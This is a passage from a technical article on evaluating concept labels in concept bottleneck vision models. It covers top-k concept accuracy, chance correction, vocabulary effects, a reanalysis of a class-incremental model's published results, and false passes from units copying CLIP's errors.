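| 88% with p = 0.0002, 12% with p = 0.05 | 74% | 63% | 88% | 88% |

Both sets of units have a top-5 accuracy of 88% with 872 candidates, but doubling the number of candidates halves the accuracy for one set and leaves it unchanged for the other. We therefore need the individual ranks, not just a single published percentage, to work out the accuracy for a different number of candidates, and the ranks are enough at least when that number is smaller.

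Averaging p over the units doesn't help. The mean p in the mixed set is 0.0062, and putting that into the formula gives a top-5 accuracy of 38% at M = 872, when the true value is 88%. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, work out the general case for top-1 accuracy. They study classifiers that must pick one label out of many, such as face recognition systems, and want to predict the accuracy with more labels than they have tested. In the notation used here, their result is

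$$\text{top-1 accuracy}=\mathbb E\big[(1-p)^{M-1}\big]$$

where the average runs over the whole distribution of p. Because $(1-p)^{M-1}$ is a convex function of p, using the mean p always gives an estimate that is too low, unless p is the same for all units.

To estimate accuracy on larger label sets, their method computes the average accuracy on subsets of every size up to the full list, fits a flexible curve for the distribution of p, and extrapolates. In simulations, its worst typical error was 3.2 percentage points when going from 500 labels to 1,000, and 9.8 points from 500 to 10,000. The error from 5,000 to 10,000 was 0.9 points. One version of an older method had a smaller error from 500 to 10,000, at 4.5 points. An evaluator with 872 concepts might therefore get a usable estimate for 1,700, but probably not for 20,000.

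The extrapolation also assumes that new labels are drawn at random from the same population as the old ones, but concept lists don't grow that way. A language model asked about a hundred more animals will produce more concepts about fur, tails and ears, which compete with the existing animal concepts but hardly at all with "a steering wheel". An earlier paper on the theory, *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016), leaves hierarchical label sets to future work, and a list containing "a mammal", "a furry animal" and "fur" is hierarchical.

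Related distractors also violate the independence assumption. If a unit responds slightly to cars, then "a bumper", "headlights" and "a license plate" may outrank its label together. For the same average number of distractors that outrank the label, more units will then have none and more will have many.

### Why correcting for chance changes so little

If the candidates were in random order, each unit's label would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to M, and top-k accuracy would be k/M on average. Hoyt and colleagues use this chance level to define an adjusted score, which is 0 at chance and 1 when every unit passes:

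$$A'=\frac{A-k/M}{1-k/M}$$

The correction needs only M and k, so a reader can apply it to published results. For the three vocabulary sizes in Javadi and colleagues' test and units with p = 0.003, it gives:

| M | Chance level at k = 5 | Top-5 accuracy | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 872 | 0.57% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| 979 | 0.51% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 1,700 | 0.29% | 42.3% | 42.2% |

The adjustment removes almost none of the difference between vocabularies because it corrects for units that pass by luck, which almost never happens with hundreds of candidates. The large drop occurs because a longer list contains more phrases that really fit the unit better than its label does.

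Adjusting for chance is worth doing when the candidate list is short. Hoyt and colleagues compared models for predicting missing facts on databases with between 14 and about 40,000 entries. With 14 candidates, 36% of random orderings place the correct one in the top 5. One model had a better mean reciprocal rank on the smallest database than on one of the large ones, but a worse one after adjustment. A concept bottleneck with 20 units has a chance level of 25% at k = 5, so a top-5 accuracy of 40% becomes 20% after adjustment.

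They also propose a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds chance. For J units and M candidates, the standard deviation of top-k accuracy under random ordering is $\sqrt{(k/M)(1-k/M)/J}$, which is 0.26 percentage points when k = 5 and J = M = 872. A model with a top-5 accuracy of 5% would then be 17 standard deviations above chance, even though 19 out of 20 units fail. The z-score is useful for ruling out a random ordering, but it's a poor guide to whether the labels are trustworthy.

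### Near-synonyms and the filter that removes them

A near-synonym of the intended label is a much stronger distractor than a random phrase. If two phrases have almost the same concept profile, small differences decide which ranks higher, and each ranks above the other about half the time. Suppose each intended label has two near-synonyms in a vocabulary of 872, and p is 0.003 for all other distractors. Top-5 accuracy then falls from 88% to about 72%. Adding about 300 ordinary distractors instead would cause the same drop.

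This is why the near-duplicate filter, with its cut-off of 0.9, matters for the test. Oikarinen and colleagues report 4,380 concepts for ImageNet with all filters on and 6,515 with only this one off, so it removes about a third of the concepts that pass the other filters. In Javadi and colleagues' model, which adds concepts in phases, leaving out duplicates nearly halves the list by the last phase.

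Both groups filter out duplicate concepts for reasons unrelated to the scores. Duplicates take up memory and make explanations longer, because they split the weight for one idea among several units. Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" in Oikarinen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model belonged to the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". But if the three units behave almost identically, their top-1 accuracy would be around 33%, however well they detect cars. A model with the filter will therefore usually have higher top-k accuracy than one without it, even if its units are no better. The CLIP cosine score changes less, since a "car" unit labeled "cars" loses only a few hundredths.

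The filter also removes some concepts that aren't synonyms. For CIFAR-10, it dropped "the ocean" because of "the sea" and "a street" because of "a road". But it also dropped "a food bowl" because of "a bowl" and "a strong engine" because of "an engine", though both dropped concepts are narrower than the ones it kept. A test on the filtered list can't show whether a "bowl" unit responds only to food bowls.

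The filter may leave some confusing pairs in the list. If it takes a plain average of the CLIP and mpnet similarities, a pair with 0.95 in CLIP's space and 0.80 in mpnet's averages 0.875 and stays in. Two wing colours could easily be such a pair. An evaluator can check by listing the hundred closest remaining pairs.

### Wrong answers that the list leaves out

A unit can only be labelled with phrases in the vocabulary, so a missing phrase can make a bad unit look good. The class-name filter, which has a cut-off of 0.85, creates such a gap. It prevents empty explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". For CIFAR-10 it removes ten concepts, including "a cat", "a deer" and "a horse", as well as "animal" (too close to "dog") and "vehicle" (too close to "automobile").

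These deletions make sense for the model's explanations, but they remove the most likely wrong answers from the test. Suppose the unit for "whiskers" has become a cat detector. If "a cat" were a candidate, it would probably rank first and reveal the problem. Without it, "whiskers" may well rank first, since CLIP tends to score cat pictures higher for "whiskers" than it scores other pictures.

The evaluator can add the class names back for the test without changing the model. This will also make some good units fail. Most CIFAR-10 pictures with whiskers show cats, so "a cat" could outrank "whiskers" for a unit that responds only to whiskers. It is best to report accuracy with and without the class names, and to inspect the units for which only a class name outranks the intended concept. Photographs of cats with hidden faces, or of other animals with whiskers, can show whether a "whiskers"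 unit responds to whiskers or to cats.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts outside a fixed list. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general summary, the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. In one example, the starting label was "pool table", but the neuron responded more strongly to generated pictures of weightlifting.

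On average, 25% of the labels were new concepts that the predefined vocabularies lacked. The method also beat CLIP-Dissect on a benchmark that measures how well a neuron's activations separate generated pictures of its label from control images. For one ImageNet network, the method averaged 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.90. Some of that advantage follows from the method's design, since it searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron strongly. Another method did better on both networks trained on Places365 when the measure was the correlation between activations and image-text similarity.

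These were ordinary neurons, not trained to match a phrase, so concept units may have fewer missing labels. The same search could still help with units that pass the test. If generated pictures of another concept activate the "striped fur" unit far more strongly than generated pictures of striped fur do, "striped fur" may have ranked first only because the list lacked a better candidate.

### Phrases that match many units

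Some phrases can rank near the top for a large share of the units because they are vague or because plain cosine favours them. Each one takes up one of the k places. If three phrases outrank the intended label for nearly every unit, top-5 accuracy is in effect top-2 accuracy.

Counting how many units have each candidate among their five best matches makes it easy to find candidates that match unusually many units. When the vocabulary is the model's own concept list, there are as many candidates as units, so the average count is exactly 5. A candidate that appears for 300 of 872 units needs a closer look.

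WPMI and SoftWPMI already penalise such phrases. For correlation, an evaluator can get a similar effect by subtracting each candidate's mean score over all units:

$$s'(q_j,p_m)=s(q_j,p_m)-\frac1J\sum_{j'=1}^{J}s(q_{j'},p_m)$$

Suppose "outdoors" has a correlation of 0.50 with a unit and an average correlation of 0.45 over all units, while "hooves" has a correlation of 0.40 with the unit and an average of 0.05. "Outdoors" ranks higher before the correction. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.05 for "outdoors" and 0.35 for "hooves", so "hooves" ranks higher afterwards.

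However, the correction can hide a real fault by making the labels look more specific than the units are. If half the units respond to outdoor scenes, "outdoors" is a fair description of what they detect, but subtracting its mean penalizes that label. The correction also makes each unit's score depend on which other units are in the test. Reports should therefore also include the uncorrected ranking and the most frequent labels with their counts.

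### Comparing models with different vocabularies

The fairest comparison uses one vocabulary for both models. The evaluator merges the two concept lists, adds the class names, removes exact repeats and ranks the combined list for every unit. This takes little computation, since each new candidate needs only one text embedding and one more column of P. Oikarinen and Weng labelled all the neurons in five layers of a network in under four minutes, using 20,000 candidates.

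Sometimes only the ranks from each model's own list are available. An evaluator can then estimate how each model would do with a shorter list of some common size M′. For a unit whose intended label ranks r-th among M candidates, imagine keeping the label and drawing M′ − 1 of the M − 1 distractors at random. The unit passes if at most k − 1 of the r − 1 better-matching distractors are in the draw, which has probability

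$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\dbinom{r-1}{i}\dbinom{M-r}{M'-1-i}}{\dbinom{M-1}{M'-1}}$$

Averaging this over the units gives the mean accuracy over all possible subsets without sampling any. For k = 1, it is the formula Zheng and colleagues use for smaller label sets. It applies to matching functions that score each candidate separately.

If 1,700 candidates are cut at random to 872 and a unit's label is kept, the unit always passes at k = 5 if its label was already in the top 5. Its chance of passing is 96% if the label ranked 6th, 75% if 8th, 47% if 10th and under 1% if 20th. Suppose model A has 872 concepts and a top-5 accuracy of 72%. Model B has 1,700 concepts and an accuracy of 66%, with another 10% of its labels spread evenly over ranks 6 to 10 and 6% over ranks 11 to 20. In random subsets of 872 concepts, B's accuracy is 74%, which is two points above A's instead of six below.

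Research on recommendation systems suggests that the subsets should not be too small. In an example from Rendle, one system ranks the right item 100th out of 10,000 in all five test cases. Another ranks it second in one case and between 212th and 5,342nd in the other four. The second system therefore places the right item in the top 10 in 20% of cases, and the first in 0%. When the right item is ranked against only 99 random others, 100th place typically becomes about second, and the first system scores 100% to the second's 57%. The score in this example became reliable only with about 5,000 of the 10,000 items.

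The problem also occurs with real systems. Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* compared recommenders on film ratings and found that small samples would have made the worst one look best, even with unlimited repeats of the test. Scaling the sampled ranks up to the full catalogue gave the right order more often, but with more noise, and the paper recommends avoiding sampling where possible. Such corrections are also limited because a sample of 100 out of 10,000 items can resolve ranks only to about 1% of the list, or 100 places, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022).

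Random subsets also bias the comparison in another way, by favouring the model with the longer list. If every intended label has two near-synonyms, halving B's list leaves each label with one on average, while each of A's labels still has both. This alone could explain B's two-point lead in the example. A combined vocabulary keeps all the synonyms for both models.

A full comparison could go as follows:

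1. Rank the combined vocabulary for the units of both models, and save the ranks. If that isn't possible, use the ranks from each model's own list.
2. Compute top-1 and top-5 accuracy with the subset formula for a range of sizes, such as 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, up to the full list.
3. Subtract chance with Hoyt and colleagues' formula, using k/M′ for each size. This mainly affects the smallest subsets.
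4. Plot adjusted accuracy against M′ for both models, with a logarithmic scale for M′.
5. For the CLIP cosine score, draw a few hundred random subsets of each size. Keep the unit's intended label in each one, find the best match and average the cosines. Measure the floor on the same subsets.
6. Repeat the comparison using only the concepts that both models have, since one model may simply have easier concepts.

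If one model's curve is higher at every M, the choice of M doesn't affect which model scores better. If the curves cross, one model ranks more labels at the very top, while the other ranks fewer extremely low. In that case the result at the full vocabulary should count most, because it compares each unit's concept with the most alternatives.

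## A published example: concept drift in a class-incremental model

Javadi and colleagues report both scores for their model CI-CBM on several datasets. CI-CBM learns classes in phases without keeping the old images, so it risks losing what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In a concept bottleneck, a unit can also keep its label while its behaviour changes. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, describe a similar problem called "interpretability concept drift", in which the reasons behind a model's predictions change over time.

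### Why old units change

The first phase is ordinary label-free training. In each later phase, the model gains units for the new classes' concepts, and training adjusts the whole bottleneck layer, including the old units. SigLIP scores the new images against every phrase in the list, and the cosine-cubed loss moves each unit's activations towards the column of scores for its phrase.

Suppose the "hooves" unit learned from horses and deer, and the next phase contains only sofas, lamps and trucks. None of these has hooves, but SigLIP still scores some of them slightly higher for "hooves" than others. Because the loss standardises each column, these small differences count as much as the difference between horses and sofas would. A unit that learns to match them may stop responding to real hooves, and the new phase has no images of hooves to correct it.

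Freezing the old units would prevent this, but Javadi and colleagues argue that it would also stop the model from adapting. They use distillation instead, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, in this case its own earlier version. Before phase t, they record the old units' activations on the new images. They then minimise

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{M_t}s_{\text{cubed}}(q_j^{t},p_j^{t})\;-\;\beta\sum_{j=1}^{M_{t-1}}s_{\text{cubed}}(q_j^{t},q_j^{t-1})$$

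where $M_t$ is the number of concepts after phase t, and all the profiles cover the new images only. The first sum is the usual loss for all units. The second rewards each old unit for responding to the new images as it did before, and β, which is 1 in the main experiments, sets its weight.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the second term holds a unit in place. Let c be the similarity between an old unit's recorded activations and its new SigLIP column. If the unit could produce any pattern of activations, the best compromise would have a similarity to the old pattern of about

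$$\frac{\beta+c}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2+2\beta c}}$$

With c = 0.2, this is 0.20 without the term, 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 5. At β = 1 the unit keeps much of its old pattern but still shifts. The activations recorded for the next phase come from the shifted unit, so small changes can add up over 20 phases.

Cosine cubed also does not change when a constant is added to a unit's activations. The term can therefore preserve a unit's pattern while its mean shifts. If plain cosine is used to match units to concepts, that shift alone can change the unit's label.

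### The test and its results

Javadi and colleagues test the model after its last phase, using a matrix P from CLIP. The three datasets differ in more than their images:

| Dataset | Candidates | Backbone | Classes per phase, longest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 872 | Pretrained on ImageNet | 5 |
| TinyImageNet | 1,700 | Pretrained on Places365 | 10 |
| ImageNet Subset | 979 | Trained on the first phase only | 40 at first, then 3 |

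The next table gives both scores with and without the distillation term. The column of standard errors, which isn't from the paper, shows each gain in top-5 accuracy divided by its standard error. The calculation treats units as independent and the two versions as separate samples.

| Dataset | Phases | Top-5 without | Top-5 with | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors | Cosine without | Cosine with |
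|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 84.7% | 87.7% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.916 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 76.5% | 87.0% | 10.5 | 5.7 | 0.891 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 68.8% | 71.8% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 70.8% | 74.7% | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 65.0% | 74.0% | 9.0 | 5.7 | 0.864 | 0.886 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 61.4% | 66.5% | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.854 | 0.869 |
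| ImageNet Subset | 5 | 54.3% | 80.6% | 26.3 | 12.9 | 0.840 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet Subset | 10 | 41.6% | 74.9% | 33.3 | 15.9 | 0.822 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet Subset | 20 | 23.6% | 57.7% | 34.1 | 16.4 | 0.786 | 0.850 |

The comparison within each row is fair because the two versions share a dataset, vocabulary, backbone and training schedule. Scores for the units added in the last phase would allow a further check. Each unit has its own weights and its own part of the loss, so the distillation term can't affect a unit in the phase that introduces it. If the last phase's units scored very differently in the two versions, something other than the distillation term would have to be responsible. The paper gives only averages over all units, so readers can't check this from the published results.

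Comparisons between datasets are not fair. With ten phases and the term, CIFAR-100 is 13 points ahead of TinyImageNet, but TinyImageNet has almost twice as many candidates. Without the term, ImageNet Subset scores 23.6% and CIFAR-100 scores 68.8%. The length of the list probably explains little of this gap, because ImageNet Subset has only 12% more candidates. But its backbone learned from only 40 classes, and each later phase adds only three. For the same reasons, gains of 34.1 and 3.0 points don't mean that the term works eleven times better on one kind of image.

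Comparing schedules within one dataset is safer, at least for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the backbone stays the same. On ImageNet Subset, the first phase has 50 classes in the two shorter schedules and 40 in the longest, so part of the drop from 80.6% to 57.7% may come from a weaker backbone.

### Which gains could be noise?

Two of the nine gains, both on CIFAR-100, are less than 1.96 standard errors. One is the 3-point gain with 20 phases from the section on top-k accuracy. Checking that gain requires a paired test or repeated runs.

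Allowing for related concepts makes the results less certain. If related concepts increase the standard error by a factor of 1.58, as in the earlier example with groups of four, the TinyImageNet gain with five phases also becomes insignificant, and the one with 20 phases is borderline. The ImageNet Subset gains remain significant. Even if the standard error tripled, as it does in the most extreme of Miller's examples, the gain of 34.1 points would still be 5.5 standard errors.

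All nine gains are positive. If the term had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 512. Comparisons on the same dataset aren't independent, because they share images and many concepts. The pattern still suggests that the term helps on CIFAR-100 too, but it's unclear by how much.

We can't calculate the standard error of the cosine score without the individual cosines, but we can put an upper bound on it. Values between a and 1 with mean S have a variance of at most (1 − S)(S − a). If no pair of labels has a cosine below 0.5, and we again treat units as independent, the standard error of the CIFAR-100 difference with 20 phases is at most 0.010, so the gain of 0.016 is at least 1.6 standard errors. If the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.13, the gain would be 2.6 standard errors. The cosine score may therefore give stronger evidence of an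 improvement here than top-5 accuracy does.

Javadi and colleagues say that they evaluate each configuration three times and report the average, but they don't give the spread, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs. They also use only one class order, shuffled with random seed 1993 to match earlier work. A different order could matter a great deal to a "hooves" unit, depending on whether the next phase adds cows or sofas. The CIFAR-100 gains of 3.0, 10.5 and 3.0 points are a reason to try several orders. If drift builds up with the number of phases, we might expect the term to help most with 20 phases, but the gain there is only 3.0 points. That smaller gain could be noise, an effect of this class order, or a real limit of distillation when each phase has images of only five classes.

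### What a cosine of 0.786 can hide

On ImageNet Subset with 20 phases and no distillation, top-5 concept accuracy is 23.6%, so for the other 76.4% of units, at least five other concepts fit better than the unit's own label. The cosine score S is still 0.786. The paper doesn't report top-1 accuracy A, but it can't be higher than 23.6%. From the formula S = A + (1 − A)w, the wrong labels must therefore have an average cosine w between 0.72 and 0.786 with the intended ones.

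This helps explain why the term raises the cosine score by only 0.064 while more than doubling top-5 accuracy. If wrong labels had an average cosine score of 0.75 in both versions, top-1 accuracy would have risen from 14% to 40%.

### Class accuracy barely changes

In the same setting, the term raises class accuracy from 66.1% to 66.9%, and it changes class accuracy by at most 1.3 points in any of the nine settings. Judged by class accuracy alone, the term would seem to hardly matter.

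The class accuracy and the concept scores are not quite comparable, because the class accuracy is averaged over all phases, including early ones in which the units have had little time to drift, while the concept scores describe only the final model. The gap in class accuracy after the last phase could be larger than the average gap.

The design of the final layer is probably a more important reason. CI-CBM retrains this layer in every phase. It has no images of old classes, so it generates features for them. For each old class, it takes the most similar new class and shifts that class's features by the difference between the two class averages. It then passes the shifted features through the current bottleneck, so the final layer learns to use the old units as they behave now, whatever they detect. Without these generated features, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20 phases is 16.9%, with or without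 the distillation term.

In another experiment, Javadi and colleagues added noise as strong as the signal to the training matrix P, and average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%. Their results are good evidence for the statement on their project page that "accuracy alone does not guarantee interpretable units".

Even so, they chose β by class accuracy, trying values from 0 to 5 and settling on 1, which had the best accuracy overall. The paper says that adding the term consistently improves accuracy, but at β = 5 the CIFAR-100 accuracies are 67.8%, 67.8% and 67.2%, all below the values without the term. A larger β might still keep the labels more accurate, and someone who relies on them might accept losing half a point of class accuracy. The paper gives concept scores only for β = 0 and β = 1, so we can't tell whether a larger β would help.

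### Training on CLIP or SigLIP

A second comparison keeps the distillation term and changes the model whose scores the units learn from.

| Dataset | Phases | Cosine, CLIP-trained | Cosine, SigLIP-trained | Top-5, CLIP-trained | Top-5, SigLIP-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.890 | 0.927 | 73.6% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.888 | 0.929 | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.890 | 0.837 | 49.4% | 71.8% |
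| CUB | 4 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 72.9% | 78.9% |
| CUB | 10 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| CUB | 20 | 0.830 | 0.837 | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 66.6% | 74.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 0.866 | 0.886 | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 0.845 | 0.869 | 57.0% | 66.5% |

SigLIP-trained units score higher in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The exceptions are the cosine for CIFAR-100 and the top-5 accuracy for CUB, both with 20 phases. In these two cases the paper bolds the lower figure, although bold marks the better result everywhere else in the table.

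For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the SigLIP-trained models are the same ones that appear in the results with the distillation term. Of the 12 figures that can therefore be checked, 11 agree. The exception is the CIFAR-100 cosine already mentioned as a possible copying error. The correct value, 0.890, is in the neighbouring cell for CLIP, so the two figures were probably swapped. The same may have happened with the CUB figures, but no other table gives them, so it is better not to rely on them. Rerunning the evaluation script in Javadi and colleagues' released code could settle the question.

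The paper also doesn't make clear which model was used to evaluate the units. It uses the letter P for both the training matrix and the evaluation matrix, and says only that this comparison changes the model used to compute P. If we take the description of the test literally, CLIP was used to evaluate every unit. In that case, the CLIP-trained units were evaluated with the same model used to train them and still scored 14 points lower than the SigLIP-trained units on CIFAR-100 with five phases. That would be strong evidence for training on SigLIP.

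However, the paper's training formulas also refer to CLIP's encoders, although the main experiments used SigLIP, so "CLIP" in the description of the test might likewise mean whichever model filled P. In that case, the test scored each set of units with its own teacher model, and part of the gap might exist because SigLIP's scores separate the candidate phrases more clearly. The code's instructions don't settle which model the test used. The SigLIP model in their examples is also a larger network than the CLIP one and takes higher-resolution images. If the comparison used these models, the gap may reflect their size as well as how they were trained.

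An evaluator could resolve the ambiguity by scoring both sets of units with both judges. If the SigLIP-trained units score higher with both CLIP and SigLIP, their advantage doesn't depend on which judge is used. Calculating the standard errors for CUB would also require the number of candidates, which the paper gives only for the other datasets.

### Measuring drift itself

Drift is a change over time, but the published scores measure the units only after the last phase. A unit that fails then may have lost its concept or never learned it. Even with the distillation term, 42.3% of the units fail at k = 5 on ImageNet Subset with 20 phases, and the results don't show how many of them passed in an earlier phase.

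Javadi and colleagues already use a measure of forgetting for classes that would work for concepts. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the top-5 accuracy, after phase i, of the units added in phase j. Average forgetting after the last phase T is then

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le i<T}a_{i,j}-a_{T,j}\Big)$$

For example, if the units from phase 1 peak at 85% accuracy and end at 60%, they contribute 25 points. Every measurement should use the same test images and the final concept list, because adding concepts to the list can by itself lower accuracy.

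Testing two more versions of the model would help show how much drift affects the scores. One would freeze each unit after its first phase, which rules out drift but also any later improvement. The other would train on the images from all phases together. The paper reports class accuracy for a model with access to all earlier images, but no concept scores. If that model's top-5 concept accuracy on ImageNet Subset were also close to 58%, most of the remaining failures would have causes other than drift.

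The links between concepts and classes can change too. *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (2025) presents MuCIL, a model designed to preserve these links as it learns new classes. A "hooves" unit might still detect hooves after its weight for "horse" falls to zero. This would not change the CLIP cosine score or top-k accuracy, because both are computed without the final layer.

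The ImageNet Subset results are strong evidence that distillation keeps units closer to the judge's scores for their concepts, but much weaker evidence that the units detect those concepts, because distillation also preserves mistakes. If the "hooves" unit learned in its first phase to respond to the grass under the horses, distillation will help preserve that response. The unit could still pass the test at the end if the judge also gives grassy pictures higher scores for "hooves".

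## False passes and false failures: when the scores disagree with what a unit detects

A unit in any label-free model can copy its teacher's mistakes and still pass the test, because CLIP, or a model much like it, supplies both the training target and the test. Other units detect their concepts well but fail because CLIP detects those concepts poorly.

### Why a perfect copy passes

Suppose label-free training succeeds completely, so that a unit's activation profile $q_j$ equals the CLIP profile $p_j$ of its intended label, apart from scale and a constant shift. The two profiles then have a correlation of 1, and every other candidate has a lower correlation unless its profile has the same shape as $p_j$. The intended label therefore ranks first, so the unit passes at every k and contributes a cosine of 1.

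This argument doesn't depend on what the images show, so it holds whether $p_j$ follows striped fur, spotted fur or a photographer's watermark. It also holds for cosine cubed, but not always for plain cosine, which can misrank even a perfect copy.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred profiles. If the angle between the unit and its intended label is less than half the angle between that label and a rival, the rival must be further away. With b as the correlation between the two concept profiles, the intended label is certain to beat the rival if

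$$\text{corr}(q_j,p_j)>\sqrt{\frac{1+b}{2}}$$

The threshold is 0.87 for b = 0.5 and 0.95 for b = 0.8. A unit below the threshold may still pass, depending on the direction in which it differs from the copy.

Testing on new images shows whether the unit can reproduce CLIP's scores outside the training set. But CLIP tends to make the same mistakes on new images, so a unit that learned those mistakes can still pass.

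Other measures can have the same weakness. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) evaluates units for newly added concepts on images of earlier classes. A vision-language model picks the 10% of these images that best match the concept's description, and the score is the share of them that the unit also ranks in its top 10%. A random ranking would score about 10%. The units learn from SigLIP's scores, so if SigLIP also picks the images, a unit that reproduces its scores perfectly gets 100%, even if the chosen images don't show the concept.

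### A "striped fur" unit that detects spots

In this invented example, CLIP swaps the meanings of "striped" and "spotted". The last column shows the standardised activation of a unit that has copied CLIP's profile for "striped fur".

| Image | True pattern | CLIP score, "striped fur" | CLIP score, "spotted fur" | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Stripes | 0.22 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Zebra | Stripes | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
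| Leopard | Spots | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.49 |
| Dalmatian | Spots | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.21 |
| Black horse | Plain | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.02 |
| Polar bear | Plain | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.02 |

The unit responds to the leopard and the dalmatian, so "striped fur" in an explanation will mislead the user. The next table ranks the two candidates by correlation for this unit and for a second unit that detects stripes without error.

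| Unit labelled "striped fur" | Correlation with "striped fur" | Correlation with "spotted fur" | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies CLIP, responds to spots | 1.00 | 0.07 | striped fur |
| Responds to stripes only | −0.23 | 0.95 | spotted fur |

The first unit has a perfect score on both tests. The second unit's label is true, but it fails top-k concept accuracy at k = 1 and its cosine similarity is below 1.

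CLIP is unlikely to confuse tigers with leopards that thoroughly, but a partial confusion is enough for a false pass. If CLIP gave any patterned coat a high score for "striped fur", a unit that copied those scores would respond to any pattern and still pass, as long as the profile for "spotted fur" differed a little.

### Evidence from images with known concepts

Measuring such copying requires images whose true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects on a white background, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained concept units on labels from several sources, then compared each unit with both its training labels and the true concepts.

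They also measured class accuracy twice, once with a final layer trained on the units' outputs and once with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. Guessing among the 36 classes gives about 3%.

| Source of training labels | Units match their training labels | Units match the true concepts | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
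| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

DINOv3 is another model that can compare images with text, and Grounding DINO is a detector that looks for objects described in words.

The units trained on noisy labels agree with those labels only 75% of the time, which is the share of labels that the noise left correct. They match the true concepts almost perfectly, so they did not learn the noise. The CLIP-trained units instead match CLIP's labels fairly well and the true concepts poorly, as expected from the copying argument.

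Grounding DINO's 85% looks high next to its class accuracy of 4%, probably because most concepts are absent from most images. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of the three attributes, a unit that always output "absent" would be right at least 70% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts at all, so its units may have learned mainly to output "absent".

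The trained final layer hides all of this, with at least 99% class accuracy in every row.

Schmalwasser and colleagues did not compute the CLIP cosine score or top-k accuracy, so the link to these scores is an inference. A test with CLIP's profiles compares the units with the kind of target they matched at 79%, not the kind they matched at 56%. We therefore expect many of them to pass, but agreement on yes-or-no labels doesn't determine a rank among candidates. The size of the gap may also be particular to Elements, because CLIP was trained mostly on photographs and coloured shapes on a white background are unusual input for it.

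### When labelling errors do harm

Random noise in a quarter of the labels hardly mattered, while CLIP's errors did. The reason is easiest to see for a linear unit trained with squared error. Let f be the vector of backbone features for an image, c the true value of the concept and c + δ the surrogate label, so δ is the labelling error. The best weights for the surrogate labels are

$$w=\mathbb E[ff^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[f(c+\delta)]=w^*+\mathbb E[ff^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[f\delta]$$

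where $w^*$ are the weights that the true labels would give. The second term is what we would get by training a unit to predict the errors themselves. It is zero if the errors are uncorrelated with every feature. Otherwise the unit learns as much of the error as its features can predict.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for a wider family of models, including those trained with squared error or cross-entropy. Label-free training uses cosine cubed, which the proof does not cover, so the condition is only a guide there.

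Their example is a labelling model that labels an image "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. The error is then 1 on every image of water without a boat. A backbone trained on photographs almost certainly has features for water, so the unit learns to respond to water.

The errors from random flips, by contrast, correlate with the concept but only narrow the gap between images with it and images without it. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The images keep their order, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

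To see which kind of error real labelling models make, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated the errors with the backbone's activations. On Elements, the average absolute correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. On the first 50 concepts of CUB, all three models' errors were also significantly correlated with the activations, while errors from randomly flipped labels were not.

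They suggest ranking labelling models by this correlation, which would put Grounding DINO first. But its units had the lowest class accuracy under the correct rule, and the three averages are very close. The correlation is more useful for showing that errors are systematic than for choosing between models that all make systematic errors.

### How often CLIP gets attributes wrong

The risk of false passes depends on how often CLIP is wrong about the concepts being tested. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP's concept scores with human labels on three datasets and trains a linear classifier on the same scores.

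| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
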